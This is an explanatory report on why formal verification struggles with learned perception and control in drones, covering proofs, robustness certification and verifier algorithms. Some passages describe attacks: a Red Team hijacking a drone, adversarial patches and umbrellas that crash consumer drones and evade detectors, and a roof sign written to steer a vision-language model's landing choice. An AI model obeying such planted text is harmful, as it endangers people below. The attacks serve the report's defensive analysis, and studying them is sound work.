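# Formal verification of deep-learning perception and control in autonomous drones: why it fails and what is used instead

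## How drone software is verified, and what changes when part of it is learned

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive computer search, to establish that a model of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have applied it to microprocessors, operating systems and parts of aircraft software. Autonomous drones are a natural candidate because a fault in flight can drop a heavy machine on people below, and test flights sample only a small share of the conditions a drone will meet. However, many drones now use deep neural networks to interpret camera images, and some also use them to choose actions. A network's behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Methods built for written rules are difficult to apply to such networks, and the degree of difficulty depends on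 which of the drone's functions the network performs.

### From camera to motors

A quadcopter inspecting a bridge uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its rotation and acceleration hundreds of times a second. A state estimator, usually a Kalman filter (a standard calculation that weighs each new measurement against a prediction), combines these readings with satellite positioning to estimate the drone's state, the numbers that describe its motion, such as position, velocity and attitude. The camera produces perhaps a million pixels in every frame. Perception software has to turn those pixels into a few usable numbers, such as the distance to the nearest girder or, where the bridge blocks satellite signals, the drone's own position. A planner uses these numbers and the mission to pick a path. The flight controller compares the path with the current state, works out the thrust and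 rotation needed to close the gap, and sets a speed for each motor. The drone moves, the camera's view changes, and the cycle, which engineers call the closed loop, begins again.

Neural networks are used most widely in perception, because nobody has found workable hand-written rules for picking out a girder in any light and against any background. Many drones keep conventional code for planning and control, while some experimental ones replace the controller with a small network that takes the drone's state as input, or use a single network for everything between the camera and the motor commands. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to four parts: sensor, perception, controller and dynamics (the physical motion). According to the paper, existing verification techniques can handle the controller and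 dynamics, though both can be complex, and the severe difficulty lies in the perception network and the camera that feeds it.

### Proving a height limit

Suppose the drone must stay at or below 120 metres. The simplest code for this sets the target height to 120 if the requested height is above 120, and otherwise sets it to the requested height. To prove that the target never exceeds 120, we check each branch. The first sets the target to exactly 120, and the second runs only when the request is 120 or less. "The target is at most 120" is therefore an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the program keeps true. By induction, it holds after any number of passes, for every possible request.

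Code that caps a variable is common in working autopilots. *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software* (2021) examines such code, including a limit on how far a drone may change its altitude within a time interval, and compares bounding a variable to introducing an invariant over it.

A target is only a number in memory, though, and a drone climbing at 8 metres per second cannot stop dead. A proof about the real height needs a model of motion. Write h for the height, v for the climbing speed (counted as zero when the drone descends), b for the deceleration the drone can always achieve, and H for the limit. The drone needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the invariant worth preserving is

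h + v²/(2b) ≤ H.

During braking, h grows at the rate v while the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, and the sum stays constant. What remains is to decide when braking must start. The limiter acts once per cycle of length T, and within one cycle the drone might accelerate upwards at some maximum rate A. The limiter therefore passes on the pilot's command only if

h + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ H,

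and brakes otherwise. With illustrative values of b = 4 and A = 5 metres per second squared and a cycle of 0.02 seconds, a drone climbing at 8 metres per second has to start braking at about 111.6 metres. Both branches preserve the invariant, and because the stopping distance is never negative, h never exceeds H.

In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues (2015) proved two limiters of this kind, for velocity and altitude, in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Both worked as intended on an actual quadcopter. The team then spent months proving that a module would keep the quadcopter inside a rectangular box. In flight, according to the team's VeriDrone project blog, the quadcopter behaved oddly at the boundaries and at one point got stuck outside them. Further tests showed that the module did not have the quadcopter's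 correct position. A limiter that receives a wrong position can follow its rule exactly and still let the drone leave the box. This weakness matters much more when the position comes from a camera and a neural network.

### What a verifier's answer means

Testing runs the system on chosen cases, which can be selected to provoke failures. In the 2026 drone-testing competition at ICST, a software-testing conference, entrants write programs that vary the size and placement of objects until the vision-based avoidance system of PX4, a widely used autopilot, crashes the drone or sends it far off its path. A crash shows that the system can fail with that arrangement of objects, but a search that finds no crash shows very little, because arrangements it never tried could still cause one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls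 this kind of search falsification and distinguishes it from model checking, which explores every possible execution of a model and ends with either a confirmation or a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. For example, suppose a tool tracks only the lowest and highest value of each variable, and the program it checks subtracts the current height from a copy of itself. The answer is always zero, but if the height lies between 0 and 120, the tool computes a range of −120 to 120 for the difference. That range includes every possible value, so anything the tool proves is true, but it also includes many impossible ones, so the tool cannot prove that the difference is small. A safety argument can tolerate this incompleteness, but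 it cannot rely on an unsound tool, which might declare an unsafe system safe.

### Verified software in flight

The best-known demonstration on real aircraft came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that focused on hacking. Researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry pilots. Professional attackers, called the "Red Team", began by breaking into both. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how they connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that they broke into the helicopter's original software in less than an hour.

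The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's code, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines by the count in DARPA's *HACMS* case study. They proved that the new software is memory-safe, which rules out the many attacks that make a program read or write memory it should not touch. They also proved that the drone discards every message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the drone. No software proof can stop a jammer from blocking messages before they reach the drone. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct, as Fisher and colleagues make clear.

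The team isolated the camera's vision software instead of verifying it. It ran the mission computer on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor). The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and a proof of some 480,000 lines; design and coding took two person-years, and the proof took eleven more. The proof establishes, among other things, that a program in one compartment can alter another compartment only through channels the designers have allowed. The team put the vision software, running on ordinary Linux, into its own compartment and gave the Red Team administrator rights inside it. The attackers destroyed the vision application during flight but did not get beyond its compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the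 helicopter's mission computer, again without affecting its safe operation.

These results are impressive but narrower than the phrase "formally verified helicopter" suggests. No theorem covers collision with terrain. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, which the team accepted because the verified mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the rewritten code had assurance against crashes and memory faults, but much less against wrong answers. The researchers proved full functional correctness for only a few modules, including a geofence that overrides other commands when the aircraft nears the edge of its permitted area. They argued only informally that the individual theorems made the whole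 system secure.

The helicopter's handling of camera data is most relevant to learned perception. A hijacked vision compartment could at worst send incorrect data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. This isolation works as long as the aircraft can fly safely without relying on its camera. A drone that steers between girders by sight has to rely on it, and a neural network can send incorrect data even without an attacker. Later work has followed the same approach. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified mission software for several cooperating drones inside an seL4 compartment in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Adoption outside such projects has been slow. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) reports that SMACCMPilot, the autopilot developed in HACMS, has not been widely adopted despite its guarantees.

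### Checking a whole mission with a solver

HACMS protected the software from intruders. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether a fixed set of flight rules completes a mission safely for every permitted arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones. The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid one cell at a time, using battery on every move. It takes the shortest route to its destination, climbing a cell when an obstacle blocks the way and stepping sideways when a no-fly zone does. The mission succeeds if the drone lands at the destination within K steps without entering an obstacle or no-fly zone, exceeding the height limit or running out of charge.

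The method turns this question round and searches for a failure. With θ for an arrangement of the surroundings, X for a sequence of drone states and Φ for the mission requirement, the query is

∃θ ∃X : Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ),

or in words: is there an arrangement, and a flight that follows the rules in it, that breaks the requirement? The researchers give this formula to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If Z3 finds some, they are a concrete counterexample, with the position of every obstacle and each step of the flight. If Z3 establishes that none exist, the rules are safe for all arrangements within the stated bounds, up to K steps.

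On a grid of 100 cells a side, the team completed 3,643 queries in which the bounds kept obstacles and zones clear of the normal route, and Z3 proved every one safe. In 3,526 queries with obstacles and zones on or near the route, it found a violation every time. In one of these, Z3 took 0.41 seconds to find a case where the drone flew into a no-fly zone lying across the early part of the route. Every query on this grid took less than ten seconds. The safe results are not very surprising. In one that Ul Ain and colleagues show, all the obstacles lie beyond the part of the grid that the drone crosses. However, one query covers every placement within the bounds, while a simulation would cover only one.

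The proof relies on a very simple model of the world. The model omits speed and momentum, the obstacles stand still, and the solver checks safety only at grid points, not between them. It also has no camera, and the flight rules instead take the true position of every obstacle as an input. The proof therefore covers what the drone does when it knows its surroundings perfectly, but not how it would get that knowledge.

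### When the rule comes from training

In a learned drone, that knowledge comes from a network. The most common building block is the ReLU, an operation that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of a ReLU network takes a list of numbers x (pixel brightnesses, say), multiplies them by a table of weights W, adds constants c, and applies the operation to each result:

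y = max(0, Wx + c).

The output of each layer is the input of the next. The final layer, usually without the ReLU, produces the answer, such as the distance to a girder in metres. Training starts from random weights. For each of a very large number of examples with known answers, a computer measures the network's error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. People choose the examples, the size of the network and the measure of error, but not the weights.

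Nothing about this arithmetic puts it beyond proof. The two-branch height limit from earlier is itself a tiny ReLU network. For a requested height r,

target = 120 − max(0, 120 − r).

A request of 80 gives 120 − 40 = 80, and a request of 150 gives 120 − 0 = 120. A ReLU never produces a negative number, so the target cannot exceed 120. The proof takes only one line because a person picked the weights and the number 120 is easy to find. A trained network might keep to the same limit with thousands of ReLUs, none of which is recognisably related to 120 metres.

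People call such networks black boxes in two different situations. In the first, a manufacturer buys a sealed perception module and can see only its inputs and outputs. Without the weights, the manufacturer has no model to reason about and can only test the module. In the second, the engineers who trained the module have every weight and could recompute any output by hand, but they would find no step in the calculation that corresponds to "girder" or "too close". In this report, "black box" means a network in the second situation unless the text states that the weights are unavailable.

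In principle, being able to read a network's weights is enough to prove properties of it. Each ReLU works like an if-statement with two branches, and once we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a single linear formula that a solver can handle. The number of combinations of active units is finite, but it can double with each added unit. Tools that reason this way already exist, including for networks inside a closed loop. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of ARCH-COMP, a recurring comparison of such tools on shared benchmark problems. Each problem has a written requirement that, like the height limit, refers to quantities in the model.

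## No written requirement says what an image shows

The requirement that engineers most want from a camera network is easy to put into words: if there is an obstacle ahead, report it. Over all possible images x, it would read

for every image x: Obstacle(x) ⟹ Report(x).

Report(x) is easy to write because it concerns only the network's output, for example that the score for "obstacle" exceeds 0.5. Obstacle(x) must be true of exactly the arrangements of pixel brightnesses that show an obstacle, and nobody knows how to write that condition. If somebody did, the drone could evaluate it directly and wouldn't need a network.

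It is hard to specify what an image shows partly because the same object can look so different from one image to the next. A girder can be rusty, wet, freshly painted, half hidden behind scaffolding or lit from behind, and each condition changes its pixels. Mitra and colleagues give a similar example from driving. They consider it unrealistic to specify lane markings by pixel colour, and much easier to bound the error in an estimated distance. A later section covers that approach.

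The other part is that pixels do not determine what is in the scene. A ball one metre wide at a distance of 10 metres fills the same area of the picture as a ball two metres wide at 20 metres. A mural of an open road can produce nearly the same pixels as the road itself. If two scenes produce the same image but only one contains an obstacle, no condition on pixels can classify both correctly. The height-limit proof did not have this problem because the height and the limit were both quantities in the model.

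Engineers can replace Obstacle(x), but each substitute changes what a proof establishes. If they use a list of images labelled by people, the requirement covers only those images. If they use a second network as the reference, a proof shows that the two networks agree, but both may make the same mistakes. If they use computer-generated images of known scenes, they know what each image shows, but the proof relies on those images resembling what a real camera records.

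### Inside the network

Conventional software would at least let engineers divide the problem into steps. A hand-written girder finder might mark edges, join them into straight lines, look for parallel pairs and compute a distance from their spacing. Each step could have its own requirement, such as "return every straight run of at least 20 edge pixels", and its own proof, as the HACMS researchers did for individual modules. Engineers would still have to judge whether parallel lines are a girder, but they could locate a fault in any earlier step.

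Training corrects only a network's final output and assigns no task to any layer, so the values computed in earlier layers are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling the weights and the constant that feed a ReLU unit doubles the unit's value, because max(0, 2z) = 2 · max(0, z). If the weights that carry its output onwards are then halved, the network still computes the same function. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged.

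A requirement such as "unit 117 must exceed 3 when a girder is in view" could hold for one network and fail for another that behaves identically on every image. Researchers sometimes find units that respond mainly to a recognisable pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. But this only describes how the units responded to the images tested, not how they should respond, so a verifier can't use it as a requirement.

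### When a score stands in for the requirement

When a network chooses the drone's actions, engineers often train it by reinforcement learning. The network, called a policy, flies a large number of simulated missions. A reward function gives or deducts points at every step, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total,

J = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …].

Since engineers write the reward function themselves, and write it precisely, it is tempting to treat it as a specification. But it only ranks policies by their average result, whereas a safety requirement rules some results out:

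for every permitted flight and every time t: distance to the nearest obstacle > 0.

Suppose a delivery earns 100 points, each second of flight costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. A cautious policy flies around a building in 40 seconds, never hits anything and scores 60. A bolder one takes a narrow gap and arrives in 20 seconds, for a score of 80, but in one flight out of 100 it hits a wall after 10 seconds and scores −1,010. Its average is

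0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,010 = 69.1,

so training favours the policy that crashes. Raising the cost of a collision to 10,000 brings the average down to about −21, and the cautious policy wins. A policy that takes the gap and crashes only once in 10,000 flights, however, scores about 79 and wins again. Whatever finite penalty the engineers choose, there is some collision rate low enough for the saved time to outweigh it. An operator may be willing to accept that rate, but a high score does not reveal what the rate is, and it is an average over flights that the simulator happened to run.

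To verify the policy, engineers need a separate requirement on what it does. If the policy takes the drone's known state as input, they can often write this requirement in terms of position and speed, although a gliding drone has no natural safe region to stay in because it cannot stop in the air. If the policy flies directly from camera images, they again lack a definition of an obstacle.

### Local robustness

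Most research on verifying image networks avoids that definition by dealing with changes to an image instead of its content. The researchers take one image x*, whose correct label people already know, and require that small changes leave the network's answer as it was. Let xᵢ be one brightness value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (a colour pixel has three of them), and let ε be the radius, the largest change allowed to any single value. Local robustness is the property

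for every x: ( |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i ) ⟹ class(x) = class(x*).

For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, the conclusion becomes |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines the property for any set of permitted changes and also requires class(x*) to be the correct label. The formula contains only pixel values and network outputs, so verification requires no other information.

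A proof of this property covers far more images than testing could. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. With a radius of 2, each value can take up to five levels, so the proof can cover about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. However, they all look almost exactly like x*. The next frame from the camera is usually outside this set and needs its own proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, shows the current state of the art. One set of problems comes from networks trained to be provably robust. A leading verifier tried to prove robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

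| Test images | Radius, in brightness levels | Correct on the unchanged image | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Training for provability at the larger radius makes a network much less accurate. On the same ten classes, the network trained for a radius of 8 labels 26 percentage points fewer of the unchanged images correctly than the one trained for a radius of 2. Networks trained only for accuracy can be much less robust. Another set of problems uses three traffic-sign networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Two of them label over 95% of German test signs correctly, but at radii from 1 to 15 levels, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and the best verifier found counterexamples to 36.

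Researchers can also write robustness properties for object detectors, which output boxes as well as labels. The contest's property for a simplified YOLO detector requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object, with sufficient confidence, under any permitted change. The best tool proved 66 of 72 such properties, on images of 52 × 52 pixels. Here too, a person first had to identify the object in the original image.

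Robustness can even conflict with correctness. For example, a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 90-degree view covers a width of 40 metres at a distance of 20 metres, so each pixel spans 4 centimetres. A wire 5 millimetres thick fills an eighth of each pixel it crosses. If the wire is 64 levels darker than the sky, it darkens those pixels by 8 levels. If the network correctly classifies the empty sky as clear, and a verifier proves that this answer is robust to changes of up to 8 levels in every pixel, then the network is guaranteed to give the same answer when the wire is there, which is wrong.

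### An edge that moves by one pixel

The opposite mismatch is more common: a trivial movement of the camera changes the pixels by far more than the radius. Consider five neighbouring pixels across the edge of a dark girder against a bright sky, before and after the picture shifts by one pixel:

0, 0, 0, 255, 255

0, 0, 255, 255, 255

The third pixel has changed by 255 levels, the maximum possible, while the radii in the table above are 1, 2 and 8. A rotation of about 0.1 degrees would cause this shift in the same imaginary camera, and a quadcopter tilts by more than that whenever it corrects its position.

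A shift of a fraction s of a pixel changes the edge pixel by up to 255s levels, so a radius of 8 allows a shift of 8/255 of a pixel, or about 0.03 pixels. For a girder 10 metres away, where one pixel spans 2 centimetres, that is a sideways movement of 0.6 millimetres. A drone moving sideways at 5 metres per second covers this distance in about an eighth of a millisecond.

Choosing a larger radius does not solve the problem. At a radius of 128, the permitted changes can turn any image into a uniform mid-grey, because no brightness value is more than 128 levels from the middle of the scale. A network that was robust at that radius around both a picture of a girder and a picture of empty sky would have to give the grey picture both labels. No network that labels the two pictures differently can therefore be proved robust around both. The set of permitted changes also does not match the changes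 a moving camera produces, since it includes huge numbers of speckled images that no camera would record and excludes the same scene viewed from a millimetre to the left.

The MetaRoom benchmark, also part of the competition, defines the permitted changes by camera movement instead. It uses indoor scenes scanned as dense point clouds, from which a computer can calculate the picture at any camera position. For a small range of positions or angles, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must prove that the network assigns the same one of 20 labels to every image within these bounds. The images measure 32 × 56 pixels, and the networks have between about 500,000 and 7 million weights. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6.

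This success rate is high, but the movements are minute, such as 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Each proof covers the movement in both directions, so a metre of straight flight would take 50,000 proofs end to end, for one scene and one heading. The six counterexamples may combine pixel values that never occur together at any real camera position, because the bounds treat every pixel as independent. A later section covers proofs that follow the camera over larger movements in flight.

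### Patches, umbrellas and signs

Movement and light alter images by accident, but an attacker can search for the alteration that does the most damage. The easiest kind to carry out in the physical world is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a network give wrong outputs when it appears in the camera's view. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting such a patch on a second drone and tested the idea on a public network and its images.

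*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) followed with real flights the same year. The victim was a very small quadcopter whose network estimates where a person stands so that the drone can follow. The attacking drone tried to lead it along a different path. The victim's average distance from that path was 0.57 metres without an attack, 0.47 metres with the attacker and no person in view, and 0.34 metres with both in view. These effects are modest. The drop from 0.57 to 0.47 metres is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, and the researchers explain that the person's own route helped to produce the 0.34 metre result. The flights did show that a patch could distract a flying drone from the person it was following.

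Later results on commercial products are more serious. A drone that follows a person usually draws a box around them in the image and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size, so it flies closer if the box shrinks. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the box shrink while the person stands still. They tested three consumer drones in ten flights each, without access to the drones' neural networks. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the team's patterns worked on these products. The strongest patterns succeeded every time against trackers whose weights the team had, but in those trials a person moved the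 drone by hand instead of letting it fly.

The team also tested whether existing alarms would detect the attacks. PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked box moves and changes size in a way that fits the object inside it, flagged about 61% of the basic attacks, but fewer than 3% once the researchers had adapted the patterns to it. Another alarm, VOGUES, still flagged about half of the adapted attacks, but it also flagged two thirds of the trials with an ordinary umbrella, which makes it hard to use outdoors.

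Attacking a drone's camera from the ground is difficult. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) points to long distances, large changes in apparent size, shifting viewpoints, light and weather, and adds that differences between cameras can make a patch unreliable. Written words may work more reliably than patterns. *CHAI* (2025) examines drones that use a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, to decide where to make an emergency landing. In its scenario, one rooftop is empty and another is crowded, and the attacker places a sign on the crowded roof, worded to make the model choose it.

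A small-perturbation proof does not cover any of these physical attacks. A printed pattern can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, and the proof no longer applies to an image if even one pixel changes by more than the radius. In the umbrella attack, each wrong output also brings the drone closer, so later frames differ more and more from any image the verifier checked in advance. The sign is an even harder case because the camera records it accurately and the model may read it correctly. The missing requirement is about what the text means, such as "ignore instructions written on roofs".

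The proofs are better suited to an attacker who alters the video data itself. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes such an attack on drone trackers, which limits every change to 0.025 of the pixel range, or about 6 brightness levels. A proof at a radius of 8 levels would protect against changes of that size in the frames it covers. Nakagawa and colleagues observe that making such changes physically would mean altering everything in the camera's view, so in practice the attacker must already have broken into the system.

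### Proofs against patches and other defined changes

However, robustness proofs can also cover changes beyond a small radius. The verifier requires a precise set of permitted changes, and researchers can define one for a patch. The pixels inside one rectangle of a given size, anywhere in the image, may take any values, and the rest stay unchanged.

One family of methods handles this set by covering parts of the picture. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a patch of 32 × 32 takes up about 2% of the area. A mask of 64 × 64 pixels hides the entire patch whenever the patch's centre falls within the middle 32 × 32 pixels of the mask. Since 224/32 = 7, a 7 × 7 grid of 49 overlapping masks always includes one that hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The system makes 49 copies of the image, each with a different mask, and runs the network on all of them. At least one copy contains nothing from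 the attacker, so if all 49 answers are the same, they match the network's answer for that clean copy.

When the answers differ, the system needs a rule for choosing among them. PatchCleanser, an established method, applies a second round of masks, so the number of network runs can grow with the square of the number of masks, towards 2,401 in this example. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round in which several masks cover each possible patch position. Covering each position twice would take 98 runs here. On standard photo datasets, with patches of up to 3% of the pixels, the method raised the share of images with a certified correct answer by up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser.

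Nakagawa and colleagues leave the network as it is and adapt the verifier. They divide the image into blocks and let the attacker change at most k of them, each by an overall amount of at most ε. Checking every choice of blocks is slow, so they replace it with one condition that is easier to handle:

(change in block 1) + (change in block 2) + … ≤ kε.

Every attack of the original kind satisfies this condition, so a proof against the larger set also covers those attacks. Their verifier proved that a network trained to resist attacks was robust on 91% of the digit images tested, while earlier methods reached at most 70%. However, ε still limits the change within a block, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pattern in full black and white unless ε is large.

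Some certified defenses only have to raise an alarm when a patch is present, without recovering the correct label. Earlier methods of this kind could not certify images that the network misclassifies, or images whose masked copies receive different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to such images. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) handles photographs that show several objects by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

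The same approach works for other changes that people can define. In one set of competition problems, a second network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that the classifier recognises all of them. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. These proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

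For drones, the most restrictive assumption in patch certification is that the patch's size is known. An object's area in the image grows with the inverse square of its distance. A pattern that fills 2% of the image at 12 metres fills about 3.6% at 9 metres, which is already beyond the largest patches in the *CertMask* tests, and 8% at 6 metres. An attack that draws the drone closer therefore invalidates the certificate once the patch outgrows the assumed size. Certification also requires a lot of computation. At 30 frames a second, 98 runs per frame would require a small onboard computer to complete nearly 3,000 runs a second. Even adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data but provides no proof of robustness, takes too much computation for small drones, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

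Most of these certificates also concern the labels a network assigns, while a drone in flight depends on positions and distances. Xie and colleagues know of no certified defence for networks that track a single object, the kind that the umbrellas misled.

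## How verifiers search a network, and why the cost grows

When engineers do have a written requirement, such as local robustness, a verifier still has to establish it for every permitted input, and there are far too many inputs to try one by one. Verifiers therefore calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once. This is fast but imprecise, so when the result is too loose to settle the question, they divide the range and calculate again. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

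g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the requirement is g ≤ 0.6. A graph shows that it holds. The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and stays there because both terms then grow equally fast. Nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to reach the same conclusion by calculation.

### Bounding and splitting

The simplest calculation is interval arithmetic, which the tool in the earlier height example used. With x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. This bounds the difference at 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the requirement. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. No single x produces both extremes, since the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1 and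 the second outputs 0 only when x is 0.5 or less.

Linear relaxation keeps part of that information by bounding each unit with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

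αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. To bound g from above, we need the upper line for the first unit, which is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for the unit that g subtracts:

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it reaches 1.5 at x = −1. The best choice is α = 0.5, which cancels x and gives a bound of 0.75 everywhere. No other slope can do better, because at x = 0.5 the lower line is zero for every slope and the upper line is 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, but a bound of 0.75 is too loose to prove the requirement.

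The next step is to cut the range at x = 0. On the left half, both units output zero, so g = 0. On the right half, the first unit passes x on unchanged and no longer needs a relaxation. The second unit could still be active or inactive, but with α = 1 its lower line gives

g(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both halves stay below 0.6, which completes the proof. This combination of cutting and bounding is called branch and bound. Good bounds make many cuts unnecessary. With intervals alone, the same proof needs at least five pieces, one from −1 to 0.6 and four more of width 0.1.

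On a larger network, α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the output towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds, working backwards from the output and replacing one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier cuts the problem into smaller pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. One common rule for choosing a cut multiplies the width of each input's range by that input's weight in the linear bound, then cuts the range of the input with the largest product. An input with weight 0.5 and a range of width 1 scores 0.5, so it is cut before an input with weight 3 and a range of width 0.1, which scores 0.3.

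Results from the 2026 verification competition (VNN-COMP) give some idea of how much cutting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never cuts. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 properties of a set of small collision-avoidance networks. Five tools that do cut each proved 139 properties of the same networks.

### Why the number of cases can double with every unit

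One cut was enough for g. In general, each undecided ReLU, which could be active or inactive within the current range, may require the verifier to consider two cases, so k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ cases. At a million cases a second, checking them all would take about 18 minutes for 30 undecided units, 13 days for 40, and 36 years for 50.

A verifier rarely has to check every case. Some combinations of active and inactive units cannot occur. In g, the first unit is inactive only if x is below 0, and the second is active only if x is above 0.5, so the first is never inactive while the second is active. A single bound can also settle many cases at once, as it did on the right half of the example, where one unit was still undecided. The running time therefore depends on how early the bounds settle cases, which cannot be predicted from the network's size alone.

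A problem set called Relusplitter makes the point directly. Its designers rewrite existing networks so that they compute exactly the same function but are harder to verify. For example, take a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active and simply passes z on. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but it contains two undecided units instead of a decided one. The two best tools in the 2026 competition solved all 120 problems in this set, while others that had done well on the original networks fell behind. NNV, for instance, settled 95% of the collision-avoidance problems but only 48% of these.

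Verifiers can split either the input ranges or the units inside the network. Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Dividing each of five input ranges into ten parts makes 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. But halving the range of each brightness value in a 32 × 32 pixel colour image would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split units on larger ReLU networks.

Better methods reduce the work but don't remove the growth. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an improvement to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a piece that cannot contain a violation. On one kind of control problem, it cut the running time by more than half. But when every undecided unit doubles the number of cases, halving the work lets a verifier handle only one more unit in the same time.

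### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The question is whether a counterexample exists, and it belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. It is NP-complete because a method that answered it quickly for every network could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, including many in scheduling, logic and circuit design.

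The reason is that ReLUs can imitate logic. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false, and consider the clause "A or not B or C". The unit

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network with one such unit per clause, all added together, outputs zero exactly when the whole formula is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so the network also adds a penalty for each variable,

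ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The requirement "the output is always above zero" then has a counterexample if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such formulas.

Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Most tool builders therefore give up speed in the hard cases, and some give up completeness and let their tools return "unknown".

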